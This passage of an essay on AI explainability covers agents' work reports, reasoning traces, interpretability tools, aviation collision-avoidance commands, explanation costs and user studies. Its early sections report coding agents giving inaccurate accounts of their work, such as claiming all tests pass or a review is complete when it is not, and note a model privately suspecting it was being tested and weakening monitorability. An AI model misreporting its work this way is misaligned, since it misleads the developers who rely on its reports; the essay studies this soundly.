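Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the log contains only reading, editing, reading and editing. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1/3. The median divergence was also 1/3 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work.

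The study then asked whether the report (R) fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / (number of steps in R)

If the agent in the example reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both steps fit the plan but only one fits the log, which gives a repair score of 0.5. A positive score means that the report describes the intended work better than the actual work. Scores were positive in 38.7% of sessions, and the median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But scores rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), which means that reports tended to favour the plan more when agents departed further from it.

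Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, then any sequence that fits the plan also fits the log, and the repair score cannot be positive. The score can rise higher as divergence grows. However, the definitions do not require reports to fit an abandoned plan better than the log, as they did in the most divergent sessions. The measure is also coarse, since a typical report contains only four claims.

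In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. In another, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command to create one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no overall rate of false claims. Their automatic judge found 35.3% of claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from that figure because the judge was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%.

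### How common false reports are

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the earlier conversation and logs, and another verified the results. At least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in 37.24% of the reports.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one, a developer complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction for creating a table. The agent had edited the code, and had a sensible reason for doing so, but its claim that the problem was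 solved, which was the part the developer cared about, was false.

Agents also misreport how much they have done on tasks they could have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on twelve models on reviewing collections of files, in tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

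By that generous standard, agents failed to cover every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed that the review was complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap at the highest rate, in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the scores for individual models may be out of date.

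An independent log makes such errors fairly easy to catch. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A developer who uses such a checker trusts the log and the checker more than the agent's own account.

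The daughter would need something similar for the care robot. A log of its motor commands could confirm that it locked the door at 18:40, but might not show whether her mother was calm or frightened afterwards. Users usually want to know about outcomes, which are harder to verify than actions.

### What an incomplete trace can still show

Several researchers think the hint experiments hold reasoning traces to too strict a standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if faithful means that everything in the trace contributed to the answer. A man who says he bought a coat because it was warm and cheap has not lied if a friend's remark also influenced him. But his explanation would be of little use to someone who needed to know about the friend. And a trace is misleading by any definition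 if it argues for a wrong answer that the model chose because of a hint.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, calls faithfulness in all situations a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need to meet. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace. METR recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan. A carpenter's pencilled measurements do not describe how she thinks, but anyone who sees 80 cm where the drawing calls for 90 can predict that the shelf will not fit.

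If a model needs its scratchpad to solve a problem, the important steps are more likely to appear there. Anthropic concedes that its quiz questions were too easy to require a scratchpad, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning. Users can also benefit from an incomplete trace. If a travel agent program writes that it will book a non-refundable hotel, the user has good reason to stop it, even if the trace leaves out other things. A trace with nothing alarming in it is much weaker evidence that the program is doing nothing wrong.

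This defence of traces depends on models continuing to need them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Users of such models could see short, accurate traces that cover less and less of what produced the answers.

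### Translating internal activity into text

Another way to get an explanation is to read a model's internal activity directly. While a language model works, its state at each point is a long list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into sentences using two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

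This training makes the descriptions informative, since the second copy cannot rebuild what the first one leaves out. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find that the model sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so, and they supported these findings with independent methods. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the user was a doctor, a description that wrongly called them a nurse might still help rebuild the activation, because the two jobs are closely related.

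*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a tool whose translations are easier to check. The tool writes example texts that should produce a given pattern of activity in a model, and a researcher can run the model on them to see whether they do. For one version of the Qwen model, the examples reproduced unfamiliar patterns better than autoencoder descriptions did. The researcher still has to work out what the examples have in common, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess moves, and could get it wrong.

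These tools are improving, but two leading research teams have moved away from seeking a complete explanation. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking their inner workings down into meaningful components. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's team now helps to investigate incidents, which often depends on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It also wants to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Lindsey considers this increasingly urgent, but calls for improving and evaluating the tools as well as deploying them, which suggests they are unfinished.

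Durán and Jongsma's objection to using one opaque program to explain another applies here, because the translator is a language model. Developers can partly answer it by checking translations against other evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The daughter cannot check a sentence on her phone this way. She might still be safer if the manufacturer used such tools to find and fix the robot's faults, but she would then be relying on the manufacturer's checks, whether or not she read a translation.

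## When explaining costs more than it is worth

An accurate explanation may be possible but not worth its cost, and the person who asks for it often doesn't pay for it. Even if engineers could trace exactly why a care robot locked a door one evening, the manufacturer might have to pay for a week's work to produce a one-sentence explanation.

| Cost | Example | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A pilot listens to reasons while another aircraft approaches | Everyone on both aircraft |
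| Attention | A rescue commander reads about a robot's route while directing a whole operation | The commander and the people waiting for help |
| Computation | A lender searches for the few facts that settled a refusal | The lender, and the applicant who waits |
| Lost performance | A robot takes a slower route because its supervisor expects it | Whoever needs the job done |
| Exposure | A bank reveals why it flagged a payment, and thieves adapt | Other customers |

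Passengers in self-driving cars can get an explanation at a bad moment, and developers may take longer to review an agent's work if it comes with reasons. Designers who leave out explanations have to give users another basis for relying on the machine, so it matters how serious these drawbacks are.

### Commands without reasons in the cockpit

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If it detects a collision risk, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. The pilots hear a phrase such as "Level off, level off" and see on their instruments which vertical speeds to fly, but they get no explanation.

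According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, a collision-avoidance advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. Pilots should start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system reverses or strengthens an earlier advisory. Speaking a twelve-word reason at an ordinary pace would take about 5 seconds.

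Pilots would often welcome a reason, because many advisories look unnecessary. The system takes no account of controllers' instructions or pilots' intentions, so it may sound an alarm about an aircraft that was already about to level off. When the advisory came, the aircraft in over two-thirds of European cases still had the separation that controllers require. But only later analysis of the data can establish whether an advisory was needed, and the guide says that the pilot "cannot (and should not)" judge this in real time.

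Pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller has ordered the opposite or they think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the reverse may fly into the other's path.

A Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided over southern Germany in July 2002, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had descended on a controller's instruction, despite an advisory from their collision-avoidance system to climb. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had issued training objectives in 1997 under which pilots should follow the advisory in such a conflict. But FlightGlobal reported that the collision made it clear that countries were not all giving their pilots the same advice.

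Pilots learn to follow these commands through training. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, covers five areas, including the theory of how the system operates and how to respond to its advisories. Pilots therefore get a global explanation of the system in a classroom, long before they need it. Evidence about the system's behaviour supports the training. Katz (2025), a review of the technology, lists TCAS and its successor among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted.

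Training does not make pilots follow every advisory. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar records of 1,176 advisories in busy European airspace. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were responding correctly in 37.9% of cases by a strict standard, and in 55% with allowances for reaction time and limits on acceleration. For orders to climb or descend, the figure never exceeded 33%. Many of the other pilots were moving in the right direction but too slowly, so the low figures do not mean most pilots ignored the system.

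EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries and asked why they do not follow advisories, which the radar study did not examine. The pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they had the other aircraft in sight. More information in the cockpit would probably not solve this. Pilots already have a display of nearby traffic, and some crews use it to choose their own manoeuvres, although it can be wrong about another aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees.

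The proposed remedies are more practice and more automation. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions in which pilots do not know that an advisory is coming. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which are among the most demanding, only about 30% of the time. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories without having to disconnect the autopilot first.

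Aviation shows that people can have good reason to follow a machine's instructions without an explanation. But pilots are professionals who study the system and practise with it, and investigators can later examine what it did. Someone who buys a care robot gets none of this, so a manufacturer that omits explanations to save time cannot cite aviation as a precedent unless it also prepares buyers to use the robot.

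### The shortest sufficient reason

Outside emergencies, the scarce resource may be computing power. A user may want to know which facts settled a decision. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. A *minimum* sufficient reason is one with the fewest facts. If the care robot has ten on/off sensors and follows its sunset rule, "it is dark and there is only one person in the hall" is a minimum sufficient reason for locking the door, because the coat sensor and the others cannot change the decision.

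A complete list of the inputs is always a sufficient reason, and producing it takes no computation. Shortening it does. The simplest method tries every set of sensors and, for each set, every possible reading of the others. Each sensor is in the set, or outside it and on, or outside it and off, so ten sensors give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A phone could check them in a moment, but with 100 sensors the number of combinations has 48 digits.

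Better methods avoid much of this work for some kinds of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much they can avoid for linear models, decision diagrams (a general form of the decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) and neural networks. "Fast" in the table means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

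| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Given these facts, how many possible cases get a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

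Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any of the problems with a technical label, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For an NP-complete problem, software can at least check a proposed answer quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, and #P-complete counting problems are probably harder still.

The third row shows why the type of model matters. A linear model adds up points for its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Software can rank the inputs by how far each could move the total against the decision, then keep the highest-ranked ones until the rest together could not reverse it. In a network, inputs can interact, so the software has to search for a small set of inputs and, for each candidate set, check that no combination of values for the other inputs would change the answer.

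Decision trees are harder to explain than their reputation suggests. People can follow a single path through a tree by eye, and that path is a sufficient reason for the result, but it may include questions whose answers did not matter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even for a plain tree.

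Finding a reason is still hard even if the user accepts one that fixes the decision in only, say, 95% of cases. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues on models written as lists of logical conditions. For these models, finding such a reason is probably harder than the problems in NP, because checking even one candidate involves counting cases. The answer is more definite for the whole system than for one decision. One evening's decision may have several sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that only one such set of inputs suffices for every case, so two engineers who find it will agree. The daughter would learn from it which sensors matter, but not what the robot does with them.

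All these results concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of how understandable a model is. A company can also settle for a short reason that may not be the shortest. It can start with all the facts and drop them one at a time, checking after each step that the rest still suffice. This is quick for linear models and trees, but for a network each check is itself a hard problem. A company that promises the applicant a short and guaranteed reason may therefore be promising more computation than it can carry out.

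### The search for common ground

Even a short reason has to connect with something the listener already knows. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) introduces a model of explanation as a search with the example of an engineer and a doctor. The engineer has to explain a diagnostic program that combines the results of many decision trees. The doctor would probably understand if the engineer compared the trees to second opinions from colleagues, but the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time.

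In the model, the explainer has N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining. The listener shares N_K of them, but neither side knows which. At each step the explainer tries one concept. If the listener knows it too, the explainer can build a bridge from it to the new idea, and the explanation succeeds. Both sides are honest, want to succeed and communicate perfectly. On average, the search takes

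N_R / (N_K + 1) steps.

With 1,000 concepts, that takes 500 steps if they share 1, 100 if they share 9, and 10 if they share 99. Sharing even a few concepts therefore saves a lot of time.

Since the two sides do not know how much they share, they have to decide when to give up. Suppose they start by thinking every possible amount of overlap equally likely. Among the first t concepts they try, the number they share could be anything from 0 to t, and on this assumption all t + 1 outcomes are equally likely. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is therefore 1/(t + 1). It follows that, after t − 1 failures, the chance of success at step t is

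1 − [1/(t + 1)] / [1/t] = 1/(t + 1).

Attempt t has a 1/(t + 1) chance of success, so the first attempt has a chance of one half, the second one third and the ninth one tenth. (The formula that Truong and colleagues print for the second attempt gives slightly less than one third, which doesn't affect the argument.) If success is worth B and each attempt costs c, attempt t is worth making only if B/(t + 1) is greater than c. When B is 20 times c, attempt 19 breaks even and attempt 20 loses, so the two should stop after 19 failures.

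The two people would almost certainly be stopping before they found common ground that exists. With 1,000 concepts, the chance that they share nothing is only 2% at that point. So Truong and colleagues are right that two honest and well-informed people can rationally abandon an explanation that was possible.

With the same numbers, the chance that all 19 attempts fail is 1 in 20, so the explanation succeeds 95% of the time, more often than the paper's title implies. The success rate is this high because the overlap assumption amounts to expecting the listener to share half of what the explainer knows. In one of the paper's simulations, the explainer has 300 concepts and expects to share about 10. The first attempt then has roughly a 3% chance of success, and starting looks worthwhile only if the benefit is about 30 times the cost of a step.

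Even that threshold can be too strict, because the rule is based only on the next step. Suppose the two know that they share exactly one of the other 999 concepts. The first step has a 1 in 999 chance of success, so under the rule they should start only if success is worth more than 999 steps. But the whole search takes 500 steps on average, so it would be worthwhile if success were worth 600 steps.

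The model's main weakness is that its explainer chooses concepts blindly. An engineer can ask the doctor what she already knows about statistics, and one answer might rule out hundreds of bad starting points. Truong and colleagues argue that real explanations are harder than their model suggests, because real concepts connect to only a few others, while in the model every concept leads to every other. The listener in the model also accepts any chain of ideas, however long. These are fair points, but they do not show that the extra difficulty outweighs what people save by asking questions.

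Truong and colleagues also conclude that greater expertise makes a machine harder to explain. If the number of shared concepts stays at 9 while the machine's knowledge grows from 1,000 concepts to 10,000, the average search lengthens from 100 steps to 1,000. But a language model trained on human writing may gain shared concepts as it grows. With 999 shared concepts out of 10,000, the average search takes 10 steps, the same as with 99 out of 1,000.

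They say that when the search fails, users must either reject a valuable output or accept it on trust. They consider trust an inferior substitute because someone who merely trusts a conclusion cannot adapt it to a new case. They also warn that users may come to trust language models because of convincing but false explanations. They recommend that machines build verifiable track records in particular fields, as calculators have.

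That recommendation is better than the claim that trust is inevitable. Whether to stop explaining depends on how useful an explanation is and how much time and effort it takes, but the doctor can't tell from either whether the diagnosis is correct. If the program has no good record, she can refuse to use it.

### Plans that need no explaining

A robot can sometimes spare people an explanation by doing what they expect. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a rescue robot in a damaged building and a commander outside with an out-of-date map. The commander expects the robot to take a certain corridor, but rubble has blocked it. The quickest remaining route goes through a gap where walls have collapsed, but the commander would need three corrections to the map to see that this route is the best. The robot could instead clear some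 rubble and take a slower route that needs only one correction. The commander is busy directing the operation, so fewer corrections may be better.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), from the same research group, calls this kind of explanation model reconciliation. The robot gives the person facts until its plan is also the best one under the person's own understanding of the task. In experiments for *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), people understood such explanations and considered them necessary.

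The 2017 planner chooses the plan and the explanation together, by making this sum as small as possible:

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

The designer sets α, which is the number of corrections worth making to save one unit of plan cost. The study gives these averages for a set of rescue maps:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
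| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 |

With these figures, the robot should choose its best plan if α is above 0.5, the expected plan if α is below about 0.13, and the compromise in between. The averages come from different groups of cases, so the thresholds are only illustrative. Still, avoiding every correction nearly tripled the cost of the plan, which in a rescue could mean that someone waits almost three times as long.

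Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander in a game that deducted points for each explanation. Even when the plan matched expectations by being the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They faced a heavy penalty for approving an impossible plan, which encouraged caution, and people cannot always work out the best route themselves. Some participants asked much more often than others, so the researchers suggest that a robot should learn α from each person it works with.

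The planning itself can take a long time. In one test problem, a cocktail-making robot needed 19 seconds to choose a plan when its model differed from the onlookers' in two respects, and more than an hour and a half when it differed in ten. The formula also counts the corrections without measuring how hard each one is to understand, as the researchers acknowledge. It also leaves out the harm that an incomplete explanation can do later. A commander who hears only about the blocked corridor doesn't learn of the new gap in the walls, and may later send a rescuer the long way round.

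### Whether understandable models are less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the common assumption that machine learning involves a similar sacrifice, in which models that people can read must be less accurate than opaque ones. If an equally accurate readable model exists, a lender cannot justify using an opaque one on the grounds of performance.

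Her argument starts from the fact that any data set is finite, so many different models may fit it almost equally well while disagreeing about individual cases. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the fraction of all the models under consideration that belong to the set, and shows that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler and still accurate model exists. This does not guarantee a simple model for every problem, since the set may be small.

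*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts the experience of Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at the company Fair, Isaac. Models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics of the applicant performed equally well on the test data, and adding complexity brought no improvement. A colleague had earlier built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights for the same data. Hoadley's additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each characteristic, did better than the opaque ones, possibly because people could find and fix faults in the additive models. More recent experiments with newer credit data also found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

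*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls the lack of a trade-off between accuracy and readability well established for tabular data, meaning data that fits into rows and columns, such as loan files or patient records. Its authors, who include Rudin, are hardly neutral, but they cite experiments going back to 1993. The finding doesn't always hold, even for tabular data, and Caruana and colleagues gave up some accuracy for a readable model in their pneumonia study.

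The evidence does not apply to camera images or ordinary language, where one pixel or one letter means little by itself and the best systems are large neural networks. A network may therefore be the best way for the care robot to recognise a person in the hall. But the decision to lock the door uses a few readings that would fit in a table, so the manufacturer would need strong evidence before claiming that only an opaque model can make that decision well.

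Rudin concedes that readable models may be hard to find, so the developer may have to spend more on computation and expert time. But the developer pays this cost once, whereas the cost of explaining an opaque model recurs each time someone questions a decision.

### Reasons that give too much away

Some explanations are easy to produce but harmful because of what they reveal. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software accepts or rejects papers. A rejected author learns that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite its articles, and is advised to add more references. The author can follow this advice without improving the paper.

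Fraud detection has the same problem. If a bank explains that it blocked a payment for exceeding €500 and going to a new recipient, an honest customer will understand the delay, but a thief will send €490 next time. The next victim's loss may be much larger than the honest customer's benefit from the explanation.

People can adapt to a rule without cheating. If a lender tells an applicant that they have too much debt, and the applicant pays some of it off, the lender has a safer customer. An explanation is exploitable when people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to indicate, as with the references and the size of the payment. A lender that refuses to explain for fear of manipulation should therefore be able to say which of its inputs people could manipulate.

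Explanations can also reveal private information. Suppose the care robot tells the daughter that it locked the door because a visitor had just left and her mother was alone. The daughter now knows that her mother had a visitor, which her mother might have preferred to keep to herself. An explanation that justifies a decision by comparing it with similar cases can also disclose details about the people in those cases.

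A bank could show its fraud rules to an auditor rather than to customers, much as the ruling in the Austrian credit case requires companies to submit trade secrets to an authority or a court. This would keep the rules from thieves, but customers would have to rely on the auditor's judgement that the rules are fair.

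## Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

Even an explanation that takes few resources to produce and reveals no secrets is useful only if it helps the person who receives it. Researchers usually test this by showing participants a problem and a machine's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and asking them to accept the answer or give a different one. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can count how often participants accept a wrong one.

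These experiments test explanations under easier conditions than the daughter would face, because participants can reject the advice, while the care robot locks the door without waiting for anyone's approval. Someone who cannot use an explanation to reject bad advice is unlikely to be able to use one to judge a machine that has already acted.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many studies only ask people how much they trust a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of systems that do not generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" later, but "weak" is more accurate because moderate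 correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they use. Results also varied across the studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Two thirds of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and trust can rise for reasons unrelated to how well a machine works. Atf and Lewis describe people in a district of Vienna who tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. Detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, not a company, had made it.

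Counting correct decisions is better, but the total can stay the same while users accept more of a machine's errors. Suppose a machine is right about 80 questions out of 100. A user accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 80 correct. Then she starts reading the machine's explanations, finds them all convincing and accepts every answer. She still gets 80 correct and trusts the machine more, but she now follows it in all 20 of its errors instead of 10.

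Researchers need to measure both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation helps people judge the machine if it widens the gap between the two. If both shares rise by the same amount, the explanation has only made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results. So they ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice,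 whether it was right or wrong.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Language models can now explain themselves in fluent prose, which might work better than the highlighted words and bar charts of older studies. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the student had to choose from eight options. Students answered alone, then saw the machine's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a short text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected another network's answer.

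| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the machine's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the machine's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read its explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found that when the machine was wrong, students answered correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell slightly after they read the explanation, from 64.81% to 62.04%. In this small group, then, the explanations didn't make the machine's errors easier or harder to spot.

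The students' own confidence mattered more. Those who were least sure of their first answer switched to the machine's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure.

The second experiment gave ten hard puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. The machine was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those who saw only the machine's answer solved 53.5%. Students who saw the answer with a written explanation solved 57.0%, and those who saw it with a heat map solved 55.0%. The last group saw the probability that the machine assigned to each of the eight options, and solved 60.5%. No group did much better than the machine alone, which would have scored 60%.

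Error recovery means rejecting a wrong machine answer and giving the right one instead. Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the machine's errors (13 of 80), and students with probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80), with 20 students and four errors in each condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but the p-value of .055 was so close to the usual threshold of .05 that the question remains open, and a larger study could settle it either way. Low recovery does not mean that students believed the machine, since with eight options they could reject its answer and still pick another wrong one.

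Cohen and colleagues toned down their claims as they revised the paper, and the later wording fits the data better. They first wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. In the current version, they call probabilities only "descriptively strongest" on the puzzles and report that no kind of extra support brought a significant gain over the machine's answer alone.

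The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Eighty students each answered ten questions, and the machine again got six of them right.

| Shown with the machine's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
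| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy can be calculated from the other two columns as 0.6 × the share of right answers accepted + 0.4 × the rate of error recovery. For the language model's explanations, this gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. With these explanations, students accepted more of the right answers, corrected more of the wrong ones, and did better than the machine alone. The improvement in accuracy is large and statistically solid, but the improvement in recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for both, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

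Explanations helped with law questions but not with puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, whereas someone with a visual puzzle has to turn the sentences back into shapes. Probabilities failed to help with the law questions, perhaps because the model often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. But the two experiments differed in the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the different results.

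In these experiments, trust ratings were an imperfect guide to how much each kind of support helped. In both comparisons, students gave the highest trust ratings to the support that helped them most, though on the puzzles the differences in trust were not significant. But on the law questions, students trusted the probabilities more than the experts' explanations (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5) and did worse with the probabilities.

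### Arguments for an answer and arguments against it

Many people who ask a language model for help cannot check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated that situation with questions from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 were right. Four were, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct judgement.

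One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that defended the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards.

The paper reports accuracy and the share of right answers accepted, and from these one can work out the share of wrong answers accepted. Call the share of right answers accepted r and the share of wrong answers accepted w. Since half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of r and 1 − w. It follows that

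w = 1 + r − 2 × accuracy

For the one-sided explanation, r was 75.0% and accuracy 58.3%, so w was 1 + 0.750 − 1.166 = 0.584, or about 58%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
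| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

(A separate count in the paper differs by a point or two, and puts wrong answers accepted at 54% both for the answer alone and for the trace.)

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support the strong wording of their abstract. They write there that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation really improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by at most two. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 8 points to 21, the same increase as with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation also widened the gap, to 17 points.

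Their own measure of false trust, the share of wrong answers among all the answers a person accepts, supports the same conclusion. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. Yet the researchers write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it.

The two-sided explanation has an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might for a patient deciding whether to take a drug that a chatbot recommends. But each group had only 25 people, and so about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With numbers that small, chance can easily move each percentage by five points, and the main text gives no significance tests. The fall from 53% to 47% might be due to chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers is somewhat less likely to be.

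The participants' sense of understanding was unreliable. They found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the reasoning trace helpful in only 56.5% of cases, although the answering model had produced it itself, faithfully or not. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case, compared with 66.7% in the second.

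### Persuasive and misleading explanations

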